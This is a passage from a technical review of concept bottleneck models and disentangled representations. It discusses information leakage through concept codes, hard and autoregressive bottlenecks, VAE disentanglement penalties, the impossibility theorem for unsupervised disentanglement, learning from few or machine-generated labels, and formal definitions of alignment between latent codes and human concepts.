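Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that leakage can occur without joint training. They used a subset of MNIST with equal numbers of odd and even digits and defined two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They reported that neither the training nor the test images included any 4s or 5s, so both concepts were false for every image and could not help separate odd from even. They trained an encoder on the concepts alone, froze it, and trained a second network to predict odd or even from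 the encoder's two concept probabilities. The second network classified 69% of the test images correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Their explanation is that a predicted probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "present" and "absent", so two images without a 4 can still get different values. The code for "is a 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with an image's position along the direction in which the images vary most. That position alone is enough to predict whether the digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy.

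Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022), in *GlanceNets*, ran a different version of the test. They trained the two codes only on 4s and 5s, then used them to classify the other eight digits with a linear classifier, which was about 64% accurate. They attribute leakage to properties that barely vary during training but are statistically related to the annotated ones. More annotations of 4s and 5s would not help, because a better code for those digits also carries more information about the shapes of the others. On this view, leakage is a failure on unfamiliar inputs, which their own model tries to reject. That cannot be the whole explanation, since Margeloiu and colleagues found leakage in X-rays from the same dataset they had trained on.

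Mahinpei and colleagues next asked whether the concepts need any meaning. They drew random planes through the space of pixel values and called each side of a plane a concept. The task was again to tell odd digits from even ones, now with the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7. A network given the pixels reached 99% accuracy.

| Random concepts | Accuracy from binary values | Accuracy from probabilities |
|---|---|---|
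| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

Mahinpei and colleagues conclude that even binary concepts can encode more than intended, and Makonnen and colleagues cite them for the claim that binary codes leak. Under the definitions above, the results in the binary column don't come from leakage as long as the binary values are correct, because a hundred random cuts contain a good deal of information about the digit. Leakage accounts for the difference between the columns, which grows from 3 to 14 percentage points.

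Another of their tests left out a concept that the task needs. Three independent numbers determine each example, the concepts are whether each number is positive, and the label is whether at least two of them are. If only two concepts are annotated, their true values determine the label when they agree, which is half the time. When they differ, the label depends on the third concept, so a network that uses only the two true values can be right at most 75% of the time. A jointly trained bottleneck with two units exceeded 90%. Each of its two codes also predicted the missing concept, with an AUC of about 0.75. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one; guessing gives 0.5.) Annotating all three concepts reduced the leakage, but the codes still predicted one another's concepts with AUCs of 0.63 to 0.67, even though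 the concepts were independent.

Removing correlations between codes did not prevent leakage either. Mahinpei and colleagues tried concept whitening, a method that decorrelates the dimensions of a latent code during training, and could still predict each of three digit concepts from any of the dimensions. Two variables can be uncorrelated and still share a lot of information, because correlation measures only linear dependence.

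### Hidden information shared between models

The Alignment Forum post *universality and hidden information in concept bottleneck* describes an experiment in which networks from separate training runs hid information in their concept codes in similar ways. Its author trained bird classifiers on CUB using the annotations of each photograph instead of the majority vote, which makes the task harder and the leakage easier to see. Joint models identified about 70% of the test birds and sequential models about 40%. When true concept values replaced all the codes, the joint models fell to about 15% and the sequential ones to about 30%.

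The codes from one joint model were then fed to the label predictor of another. The two models shared a pretrained image network, but their concept layers and label predictors started from different random weights. Accuracy barely changed. The models had learned to fit the extra information into the concept layer in much the same way and at the same speed. When only one of them used dropout, which switches off random units during training, accuracy fell noticeably but stayed far above that of a sequential model. When the models were trained with very different weights on the concept loss, neither label predictor worked well on the other model's codes.

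The extra information tended to go into concepts with low entropy, such as attributes that almost no bird has. The joint models' concept predictions differed more from those of a sequential model when the concept had low entropy, though the strength of this relation varied. A code that represents only a rare attribute is nearly constant, which leaves room for other information.

The sequential model's label predictor did better with codes from joint encoders than with codes from its own encoder, even though it had never been trained on the joint encoders' codes. A predictor can therefore use some of the hidden information without having been trained with the encoder that produced it. The joint encoder can mark a familiar concept as present when that helps identify the species. Freezing the label predictor while training the encoder would not prevent this.

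Much of the agreement seems to come from the pretrained network. Two models trained from scratch did not carry the same hidden information, but they were also far less accurate, so the comparison is inconclusive.

### Hard concepts and autoregressive prediction

Rounding erased the leaked bit in the worked example, and the first remedy that Havasi and colleagues studied works on the same principle. In a hard bottleneck, the label predictor accepts only zeros and ones and learns from the true concept values. To classify a new image, the model draws many sets of binary concepts from the predicted probabilities (200 in their experiments) and averages the resulting label predictions:

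$$p(y|x) = \mathbb{E}_{c\sim p(c|x)}\big[p(y|c)\big].$$

The probabilities still affect this average, but the label predictor cannot have learned a hidden meaning for them. In the worked example, it learns only that both labels are equally likely for either value of $c$, so it predicts 50% whether the code is 0.01 or 0.19.

Hard bottlenecks tend to be less accurate than soft ones, which pass the concept probabilities to the label predictor. Havasi and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the encoder predicting each concept separately. Suppose an animal has either fur or scales, but not both, and the encoder gives each a probability of 0.5. Sampling the two concepts independently then produces an animal with both in a quarter of the samples and one with neither in another quarter. A hard label predictor receives these impossible combinations, while a soft one receives both probabilities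 and can learn how they are related.

Their solution is autoregressive prediction, in which the encoder predicts the concepts in a fixed order and each prediction depends on the values already drawn:

$$p(c|x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} p(c_k\,|\,x,c_1,\dots,c_{k-1}).$$

If the model samples "fur", the probability of "scales" drops to zero. Interventions need an extra step, because correcting a late concept should also affect earlier ones. The model fixes the corrected values, samples the rest in order, and weights each sample by the probability it would have given the corrections. If a person confirms "scales", samples that include "fur" get a weight of zero.

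Havasi and colleagues compared the designs on CUB and on hospital records, where the task was to predict a score from 0 to 15 used to warn of a patient's deterioration. The 22 hospital concepts, such as "severe fever", came from rules applied to vital signs. Both concept sets were complete. "Concepts" in the table below is the percentage of test cases in which the model predicted every concept correctly.

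| Model | Concepts, CUB | Species, CUB | Concepts, hospital | Score, hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1 | 72.8 | 38.7 | 45.9 |
| Soft, sequential | 46.1 | 73.9 | 38.7 | 47.6 |
| Soft, joint, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 47.9 | 82.7 | 35.6 | 48.0 |
| Soft, joint, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 0.1 | 82.1 | 32.1 | 47.9 |
| Hard | 68.0 | 79.5 | 38.7 | 46.6 |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4 | 81.7 | 41.0 | 48.5 |

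The joint model with $\lambda = 0.01$ almost never got all 112 bird concepts right, yet it identified 82% of the birds, which Havasi and colleagues regard as a sign of leakage. But this measure is strict. If mistakes were independent, a model with 94% accuracy on individual concepts would get all 112 right for only one bird in a thousand. The plain hard model's lead over the soft independent one on CUB is also hard to interpret, because their encoders have the same training objective but the hard model trained for 150 epochs (passes through the data) and the soft one for 60. On the hospital data, the two models had identical concept accuracy.

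The intervention results are clearer. Correcting concepts made the soft sequential and joint models less accurate, and they still got labels wrong even when given every true concept value. The hard models improved with corrections, and the autoregressive one improved most. However, it is slower to train. Each epoch on the hospital data took 173 seconds, compared with 27 for the plain hard model.

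A test from November 2026 supports the view that hard concepts resist leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* trained several kinds of bottleneck on shuffled concept labels, so any remaining accuracy had to come from information outside the concepts. The accuracy of the hard bottlenecks and the latent class model fell to chance or close to it. The stochastic bottleneck still reached 5% accuracy on CIFAR-100, where guessing gives 1%. A "label-free" bottleneck, whose label predictor receives continuous concept scores, remained almost as accurate as with the true concept labels.

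Hard concepts reduce performance when the concept set is incomplete, because they block leaked information that the task needs. In the three-number task of Mahinpei and colleagues, a hard bottleneck with two correct concepts could not exceed 75% accuracy, while the leaky one passed 90%. On the knee X-rays, the oracle's errors of 0.59 to 0.80 indicate roughly what a hard bottleneck with one concept could achieve. When Havasi and colleagues withheld groups of concepts from their models, the hard autoregressive model fell behind the soft joint one, so modelling the dependence between concepts did not make up for the missing ones.

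To diagnose the problem, they define a completeness score, the share of the available information about the label that the concepts contain:

$$\mathcal C = \frac{I(Y;C)}{I(Y;C,X)}.$$

A score of 1 means that the image adds no information about the label beyond what the concepts provide. In the earlier task of finding red squares in the left half, with only shape and colour annotated, the label has 0.54 bits of entropy. The concepts supply 0.29 bits, so the score is 0.29/0.54, or about 0.54. For such cases, Havasi and colleagues add a residual channel of unannotated binary units to carry the missing information outside the concept codes. Espinosa Zarlenga argues instead that some leakage within the codes can be harmless.

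## Disentanglement, and why it needs labels

A colour code leaks when it also stores position, because one number then responds to two factors. If a network could learn without labels to give each factor its own dimension, it would avoid this leakage and nobody would have to annotate thousands of images. For several years, researchers tried to achieve this by adding penalties to the VAE objective.

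### Separate factors in separate dimensions

A code is disentangled if each latent dimension responds to at most one generative factor. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, point out that no formal definition is widely accepted, and they start from the slightly different idea that a change in one factor should change one dimension. The two criteria give different results for a code that uses two dimensions for an object's position, one for which half of the image it is in and one for its place within that half. This code meets the first criterion because neither dimension responds to shape or colour, but it fails the second because moving the object can change both dimensions.

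A disentangled code can still be hard to read. Colour may occupy the first dimension or the seventh, and high values may mean red or blue. Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026), in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, note that a VAE's dimensions can swap places between training runs, so someone has to work out afterwards what each one represents.

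### Penalties meant to separate the factors

The simplest change to the VAE objective puts a heavier weight on its KL term. The beta-VAE maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z|x)}\big[\log p_\theta(x|z)\big]-\beta\,D_{KL}\big(q_\phi(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big),\qquad \beta>1.$$

This increases the penalty on information in the code. The colour dimension in the earlier example added 1.25 nats per image to the loss. With $\beta = 4$ it adds 5 nats, so keeping it in that form lowers the loss only if it improves the reconstruction by more than 5. The hope is that storing each factor separately is the most efficient way to use limited capacity. A variant called AnnealedVAE gradually increases the capacity during training, so that the network can learn one factor at a time, starting with the one that most improves the reconstruction. Lang and colleagues suggest that a large $\beta$ suits images, which are highly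 redundant, but can discard useful information from tabular data.

The average KL term charges for information and for the distance of the overall distribution of codes, $q(z)$, from the prior. That distance splits further, which gives three parts:

$$\underbrace{I(x;z)}_{\text{information}}+\underbrace{D_{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big)}_{\text{total correlation}}+\underbrace{\sum_j D_{KL}\big(q(z_j)\,\|\,p(z_j)\big)}_{\text{shape of each dimension}}.$$

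The beta-VAE penalises all three, including the information the decoder needs to reconstruct the image. *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs* (2018) introduced the beta-TCVAE, which puts the extra weight on total correlation alone. Total correlation measures statistical dependence between dimensions and is zero only when they are independent. For example, if two dimensions both record whether the shape is red or blue, their total correlation is one bit.

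Computing this quantity exactly would require the whole dataset at every training step, so the beta-TCVAE estimates it from a small batch of images. FactorVAE uses the same penalty but estimates it by training a second network to distinguish real codes from codes whose dimensions have been shuffled between images. The better that network can tell them apart, the more dependent the dimensions are.

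DIP-VAE penalises covariance, which captures only linear dependence. Its first version looks at the means $\mu(x)$ that the encoder outputs and subtracts

$$\lambda_{od}\sum_{i\neq j}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(\mu(x))\big]_{ij}^2+\lambda_d\sum_i\Big(\big[\mathrm{Cov}(\mu(x))\big]_{ii}-1\Big)^2$$

from the VAE objective. The first sum pushes the covariance between different dimensions towards zero, and the second pushes each dimension's variance towards 1. The second version applies the same penalty to codes sampled from the encoder.

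None of these penalties refers to the generative factors, so a code can mix factors without increasing them. Suppose one dimension of the toy code gives the colour, and another is 1 for red squares and blue circles and 0 for the rest. Across the dataset, these two numbers are independent fair bits, just as separate numbers for colour and shape would be. Both codes contain the same two bits of information and have zero total correlation and covariance. But changing only the colour always changes both numbers in the mixed code. A flexible decoder can reconstruct the images equally well from either code.

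*Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs* acknowledged that there was no strong evidence linking independent dimensions to disentanglement, but found a strong relation between the two in its own experiments.

### The impossibility argument

Locatello and colleagues proved that no method can solve the problem in general without labels or further assumptions. Their argument has four premises:

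1. At least two continuous factors generate the data, and they are statistically independent.
2. The learner sees only the resulting images, never the factor values.
3. The process that turns factors into images can be any function.
4. In a disentangled code, a change in one factor changes only one dimension.

A rotation shows why these premises rule out success. Let $z_1$ be the shade of a shape and $z_2$ its position, each with an independent standard Gaussian distribution. Define two new variables by rotating the axes through 45 degrees:

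$$u_1=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad u_2=\frac{z_2-z_1}{\sqrt2}.$$

Each new variable has mean 0 and variance $\tfrac12+\tfrac12=1$. Their covariance is $\tfrac12(1-1)=0$, and since they are jointly Gaussian, they are independent. The pair $(u_1,u_2)$ therefore has the same distribution as $(z_1,z_2)$.

In a second possible world, $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the true factors. Its generator, which premise 3 allows, rotates them back into shade and position and then draws the same picture as before. The two worlds produce the same images with the same probabilities, so by premise 2 the learner cannot distinguish them.

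A given method therefore produces the same code in both worlds. Suppose this code is perfectly disentangled in the first world, with one dimension for shade and one for position. In the second world, changing $u_1$ by 1 changes both shade and position by 0.71, so both dimensions of the code change. By premise 4, the code is entangled there. No code can be disentangled in both worlds, and we can't tell from the images which world produced them.

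The proof extends this to independent factors with any continuous distribution. It converts each factor to a Gaussian, applies a rotation or reflection that mixes all of them, and converts the results back. The mixed factors have the original distribution, but each depends on every original factor. Infinitely many such transformations exist. Labels distinguish the original factors from the mixed ones, because the same image has a shade of 1 under the original factors and a first factor of, say, 1.41 under the mixed ones.

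Locatello and colleagues stress that the theorem does not rule out disentanglement without labels in practice, because real data may have structure that a suitable model can exploit. To test whether existing methods exploit such structure, they trained more than 12,000 models using six methods and seven datasets, with six penalty strengths and 50 random starting points for each method.

Stronger penalties generally reduced the total correlation of codes sampled from the encoder, as intended. However, researchers usually use the encoder's mean as the representation, and the total correlation of the means tended to rise. The exception was the first version of DIP-VAE, which penalises the covariance of the means directly.

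Disentanglement depended heavily on the random seed. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores, and method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The seed accounted for the rest, and a run with a good seed often beat one with a better setting but a bad seed. Measures that need no labels, such as reconstruction error and the ELBO, did not reliably identify the good runs.

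Settings chosen on one dataset did not transfer well to others either. A chosen setting did at least as well as a random model in 81% of trials when the dataset and the disentanglement measure stayed the same. This fell to 59% on a different dataset, and to 55% when the measure changed too. All seven datasets were simple, and Locatello and colleagues fixed the range of penalty strengths in advance, so better settings may exist. But without labels, users would still have no reliable way to find them.

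### The claim that orthogonal influence is enough

Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, replace premise 3. In their account, the process that turns factors into images cannot be any function, because each factor must affect the image in its own way. They treat an image with $n$ pixels as a point in $n$-dimensional space, so a small change in a factor moves the point in some direction. For any two factors, these directions must be at right angles:

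$$\frac{\partial x}{\partial z_i}\cdot\frac{\partial x}{\partial z_j}=0\qquad\text{for } i\neq j.$$

A further technical condition rules out effects that appear only when several factors vary together.

In the rotation example, suppose a small change in shade moves the image three times as far as an equal change in position, and at right angles to it. The directions for $u_1$ and $u_2$ then have a dot product of $\tfrac12(1^2-3^2)=-4$, so they are not at right angles and the second world fails the condition. If shade and position move the image equally far, the dot product is zero and both worlds satisfy the condition.

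For independent factors, Simon and colleagues therefore also require that at most one be Gaussian, which excludes the standard counterexample. A rotation is usually detectable with other distributions. For example, if both factors are uniform, their possible values fill a square, and rotating it by 45 degrees turns it into a diamond.

Their second result drops the independence assumption from premise 1. Instead, it requires the factors to have limited ranges and every combination of their values to be possible, even if some are rare. Their example is a ball on a rectangular field, whose position can be described by length and width or by distance from the centre and angle. In both descriptions, changing one factor moves the ball at right angles to changing the other, so orthogonality alone doesn't determine which to use. Every combination of length and width can occur, but the greatest possible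 distance from the centre depends on the angle, so of the two descriptions, only length and width meets the requirement.

Simon and colleagues tested the theory with normalizing flows, reversible networks that map codes to data. They trained 720 of them on artificial data that met the theory's assumptions. Flows with a penalty for non-orthogonal directions often recovered the factors almost perfectly, while flows without it consistently failed.

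They also offer an explanation for why VAEs partly succeed. A standard VAE encoder treats its uncertainty about each dimension as independent, which indirectly favours orthogonal directions. Suppose that, given an image, the true uncertainty has a standard deviation of 0.1 for shade and 0.5 for position. After the 45-degree rotation, the errors in $u_1$ and $u_2$ are correlated. The encoder cannot represent this correlation, so the ELBO falls by about 0.96 nats per image. If both standard deviations were equal, the rotation would not change the ELBO.

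To test this explanation, they gave a beta-VAE a more flexible encoder that can represent such correlations. Its disentanglement score (from 0 to 1) fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites and from 0.53 to 0.18 on Shapes3D. This supports the idea that the encoder matters as well as the penalty. But the unmodified beta-VAE's score on Shapes3D had a standard deviation of 0.30 across ten runs, so the outcome depended heavily on chance.

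These results are consistent with the impossibility theorem, which allows this kind of assumption, but it is unclear whether human concepts satisfy it. Brightening the light and making a grey wing whiter change many of the same pixels in the same direction, so their effects are unlikely to be at right angles. Some combinations of concepts are also impossible, such as "bald" and "bangs", which are both CelebA attributes. Even where the theory applies, it recovers the factors only up to their order and a rescaling of each one, so a model can separate colour from position, but someone still has to label which is which.

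### How few labels are enough

A small number of labels can resolve much of the ambiguity. In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) trained more than 52,000 models on four datasets of computer-drawn images or photographed toys, with factor values for only 100 or 1,000 images. In dSprites, one of the four datasets, 100 images are 0.01% of the total.

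They first used the labels only to choose among finished models. For each method, they trained 36 VAEs without labels, scored them on the labelled images and kept the best. Two of the three scores they tried agreed well with a more thorough test on 10,000 images, even with just 100 labels. The third, which required a classifier for every dimension, was less reliable. One dataset, for example, contained 183 types of car, so 100 images could not include one of each.

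They then used the labels in training by adding a penalty to the VAE objective:

$$R_s=-\sum_i\Big[c_i\log\sigma(\mu_i(x))+(1-c_i)\log\big(1-\sigma(\mu_i(x))\big)\Big],$$

where $c_i$ is the value of factor $i$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. This is the same cross-entropy that a concept bottleneck uses as its concept loss. It ties the first factor to the first dimension, the second to the second, and so on, and it determines which end of each scale is high. The remaining images contribute only through the usual VAE objective.

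With 100 labelled images, models trained this way beat those that used labels only for selection in 70.5% of comparisons. Networks trained on the labelled images alone did worse than those that also used the unlabelled ones.

Imprecise labels still helped. When Locatello and colleagues reduced every factor to at most five values, training with labels did better in 64.8% of comparisons. It did better in 67.5% when each label had a 10% chance of being random. With labels for only two factors, the advantage disappeared at 100 images but returned at 1,000. They recommend labelling more factors coarsely rather than fewer precisely.

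*Is Disentanglement all you need?* compared concept bottlenecks with VAEs trained on pairs of images that differ in only a few concepts. On dSprites and Shapes3D, both methods needed labels for almost 40% of the training images before their average concept accuracy passed 60%.

The two studies measured different things, which probably explains much of the gap. A model can reserve one dimension for position and still fail to predict which of 32 places a shape occupies. A few labels may be enough to show which dimension belongs to which factor, but predicting exact values from an image is harder. The supervision also differed, since the VAEs in the comparison learned from pairs rather than factor values.

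Concept bottlenecks needed fewer labels than the VAEs to reach a given accuracy, and they were less affected by how many pixels a concept changes. The comparison calls a concept "loud" if changing its value changes the image greatly. A VAE learns loud concepts first because they matter most for reconstruction. When horizontal and vertical position were much louder than the other three concepts, the VAE learned those three poorly, while the concept bottleneck was much less affected. This is a serious limitation of VAEs for a concept such as "bone spur", which may occupy a tiny part of an X-ray.

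Another method used only 500 labelled images to extract concepts from a network already trained on the final task. It worked well for concepts the task depended on but was less accurate for others, presumably because representing them would have helped little with the task.

### Experts, copied labels and vision-language models

Computer-drawn datasets come with labels, but people have to label photographs and X-rays. Recognising a concept in a medical image may take years of training, and experts are expensive.

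Copying labels across a class reduces the number of judgements needed. The version of CUB used for evaluating vision-language models has about 4,800 training images and 112 attributes, so labelling each image separately takes over 500,000 judgements. Making one list for each of the 200 species takes 22,400. But if two attributes have matching values in every species, the copied labels can't be used to tell which of the two a unit represents.

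Researchers have increasingly turned to vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, for labels. CLIP scores how well an image matches a phrase such as "yellow crown". Grounding DINO searches for the part of an image that a phrase describes, and LLaVA answers questions about an image. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Barbiero and colleagues, 2026) compared these models' labels with the reference annotations of three datasets. In the table, the first number is precision, the share of the model's labels that are correct, and the second is recall, the share of true labels that the model finds.

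| Annotator | Shapes3D | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

The models did worst on Shapes3D, whose concepts are plain colours, sizes and shapes. Debole and colleagues suspect that the artificial scenes differ too much from the images the models were trained on. They did not test larger models because of the computing required. The annotating models date from 2021 to 2024, and current ones would probably make fewer such mistakes.

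They also trained concept bottlenecks on each source of labels, using the same list of concepts. The table shows a standard bottleneck trained on the reference labels, a "label-free" bottleneck trained on CLIP scores, and a third trained on Grounding DINO's labels. The F1 scores combine precision and recall for the final prediction.

| Dataset | Source of concept labels | Final F1 | Concept accuracy | Leakage | Disentanglement |
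|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | Reference | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| Shapes3D | CLIP | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| Shapes3D | Grounding DINO | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| CelebA | Reference | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| CelebA | CLIP | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| CelebA | Grounding DINO | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| CUB | Reference | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| CUB | CLIP | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
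| CUB | Grounding DINO | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.60 |

Debole and colleagues describe concept accuracy as an AUC, but many of their values are far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. A later paper by several of the same researchers reports 0.72 for the CLIP-trained model on Shapes3D, where Debole and colleagues report 0.31. The column is therefore safer to read as a ranking than as absolute values.

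Accuracy on the final label was a poor measure of concept quality. On Shapes3D, where the task was to detect a red pill-shaped object, the CLIP-trained model was almost as accurate as the reference model, even though its concepts were much worse. On CelebA, both models trained on machine labels predicted the final label better than the reference model did.

According to the study's abstract, concept accuracy and concept quality are not strongly correlated, but the detailed results are more mixed. Across 75 trained models, concept accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.86 with disentanglement. More accurate concepts also had fewer unwanted correlations with one another. Leakage, however, tracked neither disentanglement nor these unwanted correlations. On CUB, the reference model had the most accurate and best-separated concepts, but it also leaked the most.

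The leakage score compares how well a simple classifier predicts the final label from the model's concepts with how well it does from the true ones. A low score is reassuring only if the model also performs well, because a model that predicts labels badly tends to score low too. The model trained on Grounding DINO's labels, for example, predicted badly and scored low on Shapes3D.

### Combining a few expert labels with a pretrained model

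*Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) uses a pretrained model, CLIP, to spread a small number of expert labels across a dataset. CLIP's answers about individual images may be wrong, but images with similar content still tend to have similar codes, so the method keeps the codes and discards the answers.

For each concept, a statistical model called a Gaussian process learns from the labelled images and predicts the concept in the others. It gives more weight to labelled images with similar codes. The similarity between two codes $a$ and $b$ is proportional to

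$$\exp\left(-\frac{\|a-b\|^2}{2\rho^2}\right),$$

where training sets the length $\rho$. Relative to two identical codes, the similarity is 0.61 at a distance of $\rho$ and only 0.01 at $3\rho$. The prediction is less certain when no labelled image is close, so the method can ask the expert about the concepts it is least sure of. A linear layer then predicts the final label from the concept scores.

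The experiments began with 40 labelled images and added 60 at a time until there were 340. That is about 1% of the training images for Shapes3D and CelebA, but a considerably larger share for CUB and for Derma, a dataset of skin-lesion photographs. The table compares the CLIP version of the hybrid with standard concept bottlenecks trained on either the same number of labelled images or all of them.

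| Dataset | Share labelled | Concept F1, hybrid | Concept F1, standard, same number | Concept F1, standard, all labels | Disentanglement, hybrid | Disentanglement, standard, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 0.71% | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| CelebA | 1.4% | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Derma | 4.8% | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| CUB | 7.0% | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

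With the same number of labelled images, the hybrid predicted concepts more accurately than the standard bottleneck on all four datasets. It was also more accurate than the bottlenecks trained entirely on machine labels, and its predicted probabilities were much closer to how often the concepts were present. Part of the benefit came from the pretrained codes. When Debole and colleagues replaced CLIP with DINO, a model trained on images alone, a simple linear classifier on the same codes did about as well as the Gaussian process on CelebA and Derma.

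Separating the concepts took more labels than predicting them. On CelebA, the hybrid came within 0.08 of the fully labelled model's concept F1, but its disentanglement score was little more than half as high. Many facial attributes occur together, so a model can often predict one from signs of another. A few hundred faces may include too few exceptions for the model to learn to tell the attributes apart.

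## Alignment: when a latent code means what its label says

A latent dimension can respond to a single concept and still be hard to read. Suppose one number in the toy code depends only on position, and the eight places from left to right give the values 5, 2, 7, 1, 8, 3, 6 and 4. The dimension is disentangled and carries all three bits about position, but a reader would need a lookup table to interpret it. A rise from 3 to 4 means the shape moved two places to the right, and a rise from 4 to 5 means it jumped from the far right to the far left.

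### Disentanglement plus a monotonic map

Marconato and colleagues defined alignment to exclude such codes. They start from the generative factors $G_i$ that a person understands and set two conditions:

1. Disentanglement: each of these factors has its own latent dimension $Z_j$, and fixing the factor fixes $Z_j$, whatever the other factors do.
2. Monotonicity: $Z_j=\mu_j(G_i)$, where the function $\mu_j$ either always rises or always falls.

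The scrambled position code meets the first condition but not the second. The second condition matters for graded concepts such as size. It adds almost nothing for a yes-or-no concept, because any function that gives "yes" and "no" different values either rises or falls. For a concept with several unordered values, such as ten wall colours, "rising" has no meaning, so the definition has to be extended.

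*Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) proves that an aligned code does not leak. The colour logit whose magnitude stored position, for example, fails the first condition because moving the shape changes the logit but not the colour. The proof applies only to inputs on which the code remains aligned. If an encoder is trained on shapes at the centre of the image, its "size" code may contain no information about position there but contain some when a shape appears near the edge.

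### The name transfer game

The 2023 work also adds a human observer to the definition. A machine computes its codes for an image, and a person describes the same image with their own concepts. Alignment depends on whether the person can transfer the names of those concepts to the machine's codes without changing what the names mean.

In the name transfer game, a person has a set of knobs, each controlling one concept, and a display of the machine's codes. If they turn the "size" knob and one code rises steadily while the others stay still, they name that code "size". Disentanglement ensures that no unrelated code moves, and monotonicity lets the person predict which way the right one will move. The codes may be noisy, as long as the noise is independent of the other concepts and each code's average value always rises or always falls as its concept increases.

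The factors that produced a photograph can't be adjusted directly, so in practice people name latent codes by running annotated images through the encoder and looking for codes that match the annotations. In a concept bottleneck model, training assigns the names in advance, so the same procedure can be used to check them.

A person may not understand a model even if its codes pass the game, since they may be inattentive or overwhelmed by information. Not every code has to pass perfectly, either. People communicate well enough when they mean slightly different things by the same word, and explaining whether an apple is ripe may require a reliable code for "red" but not for "blue".

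### Whether generative factors can stand in for a person's concepts

Nobody can observe a person's concepts directly, so Marconato and colleagues assumed that some of the generative factors could stand in for them, such as position and shape in dSprites and hair colour in CelebA.

The assumption is plausible for position but can fail even in simple drawings. A square rotated by 90 degrees looks unrotated, so the angle a viewer perceives differs from the angle the drawing program used. *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* gives two further counterexamples. A colour-blind person may be unable to distinguish wavelengths that affect the image. The biological processes that ripen an apple affect how it looks, but most people know nothing about them and think in terms of redness. The right concepts also depend on who is asking. A doctor may need "intraepithelial" in an explanation,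 though the word would mean nothing to a patient.

The 2023 definition can avoid the assumption by replacing the generative factors with the person's own concepts. The annotations must then come from that person, and the work leaves open how to collect enough of them. Labels from crowdworkers or a language model may use a familiar name for a slightly different concept.

The main analysis in *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (2025) still assumes that human concepts match the causal variables behind the data, except that the variables may be reordered and each may be transformed separately. An extension allows a concept to depend on a group of variables. Researchers can't check either version of this assumption on photographs, because they have no list of the true causal variables.

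### Five hard cases

If the first dimension of a code holds colour and the second holds shape, swapping them leaves the code aligned, because a person can discover the new order by varying each dimension and seeing what changes. But the units in a concept bottleneck already have names, so one called "wing colour" that responds only to bill shape could mislead users even if the code is aligned. Alignment means that correct names exist for the codes, but concept annotations are needed to match each name to the right code.

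A code whose sign is flipped, so that it falls as size increases, is also aligned. A user who assumes that a high value means a large size will misread the code until they test it.

The variables $u_1$ and $u_2$ from the impossibility argument are shade and position rotated by 45 degrees. Each mixes the two, so they fail the first condition. But if the original axes were horizontal and vertical position, the rotated axes would measure position along the two diagonals, which a person can easily understand. Marconato and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and rule out mixing as a precaution.

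The 2023 work relaxes the rule with block-wise alignment. It sorts concepts and codes into groups and allows mixing within a group only if the mixture is reversible and a person can predict its behaviour. Block-wise alignment also covers an unordered concept stored as several yes-or-no codes, one for each value. "Nose shape" and "sky colour" should not share a group, but there is no general test for which mixtures a person can follow.

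**Two codes for one concept.** A model may store temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. The definition allows this because each code can be traced to the same concept. However, it can cause problems during an intervention, because correcting only the Celsius code leaves the old temperature in the Fahrenheit code.

A latent code can be aligned with a concept even if that concept is correlated with others. Yellow crowns and yellow breasts, for example, occur together because a bird's species influences both. Alignment depends on whether the crown's code changes when the breast changes and the crown stays the same. But alignment is hard to verify if the two features always occur together in the dataset.

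Causal links between concepts raise a further problem. Heating a piece of metal changes its colour, so it should change both the temperature code and the colour code. But if a person corrects the temperature code directly and the model has no link between the two codes, the colour code stays the same, contrary to what the person knows about hot metal. *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* therefore describes a stronger requirement, that changing a concept and changing its code must have matching consequences. A standard concept bottleneck does not meet this requirement for causally linked concepts.

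### Counting the possible meanings

A small example shows how much each requirement contributes. If we ignore position in the toy world, shape and colour give four combinations: red square, red circle, blue square and blue circle. The code has two binary dimensions, so it can take four values. An encoder that gives every image of a combination the same code can assign codes to the four combinations in $4^4=256$ ways. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) uses this count for a similar example.

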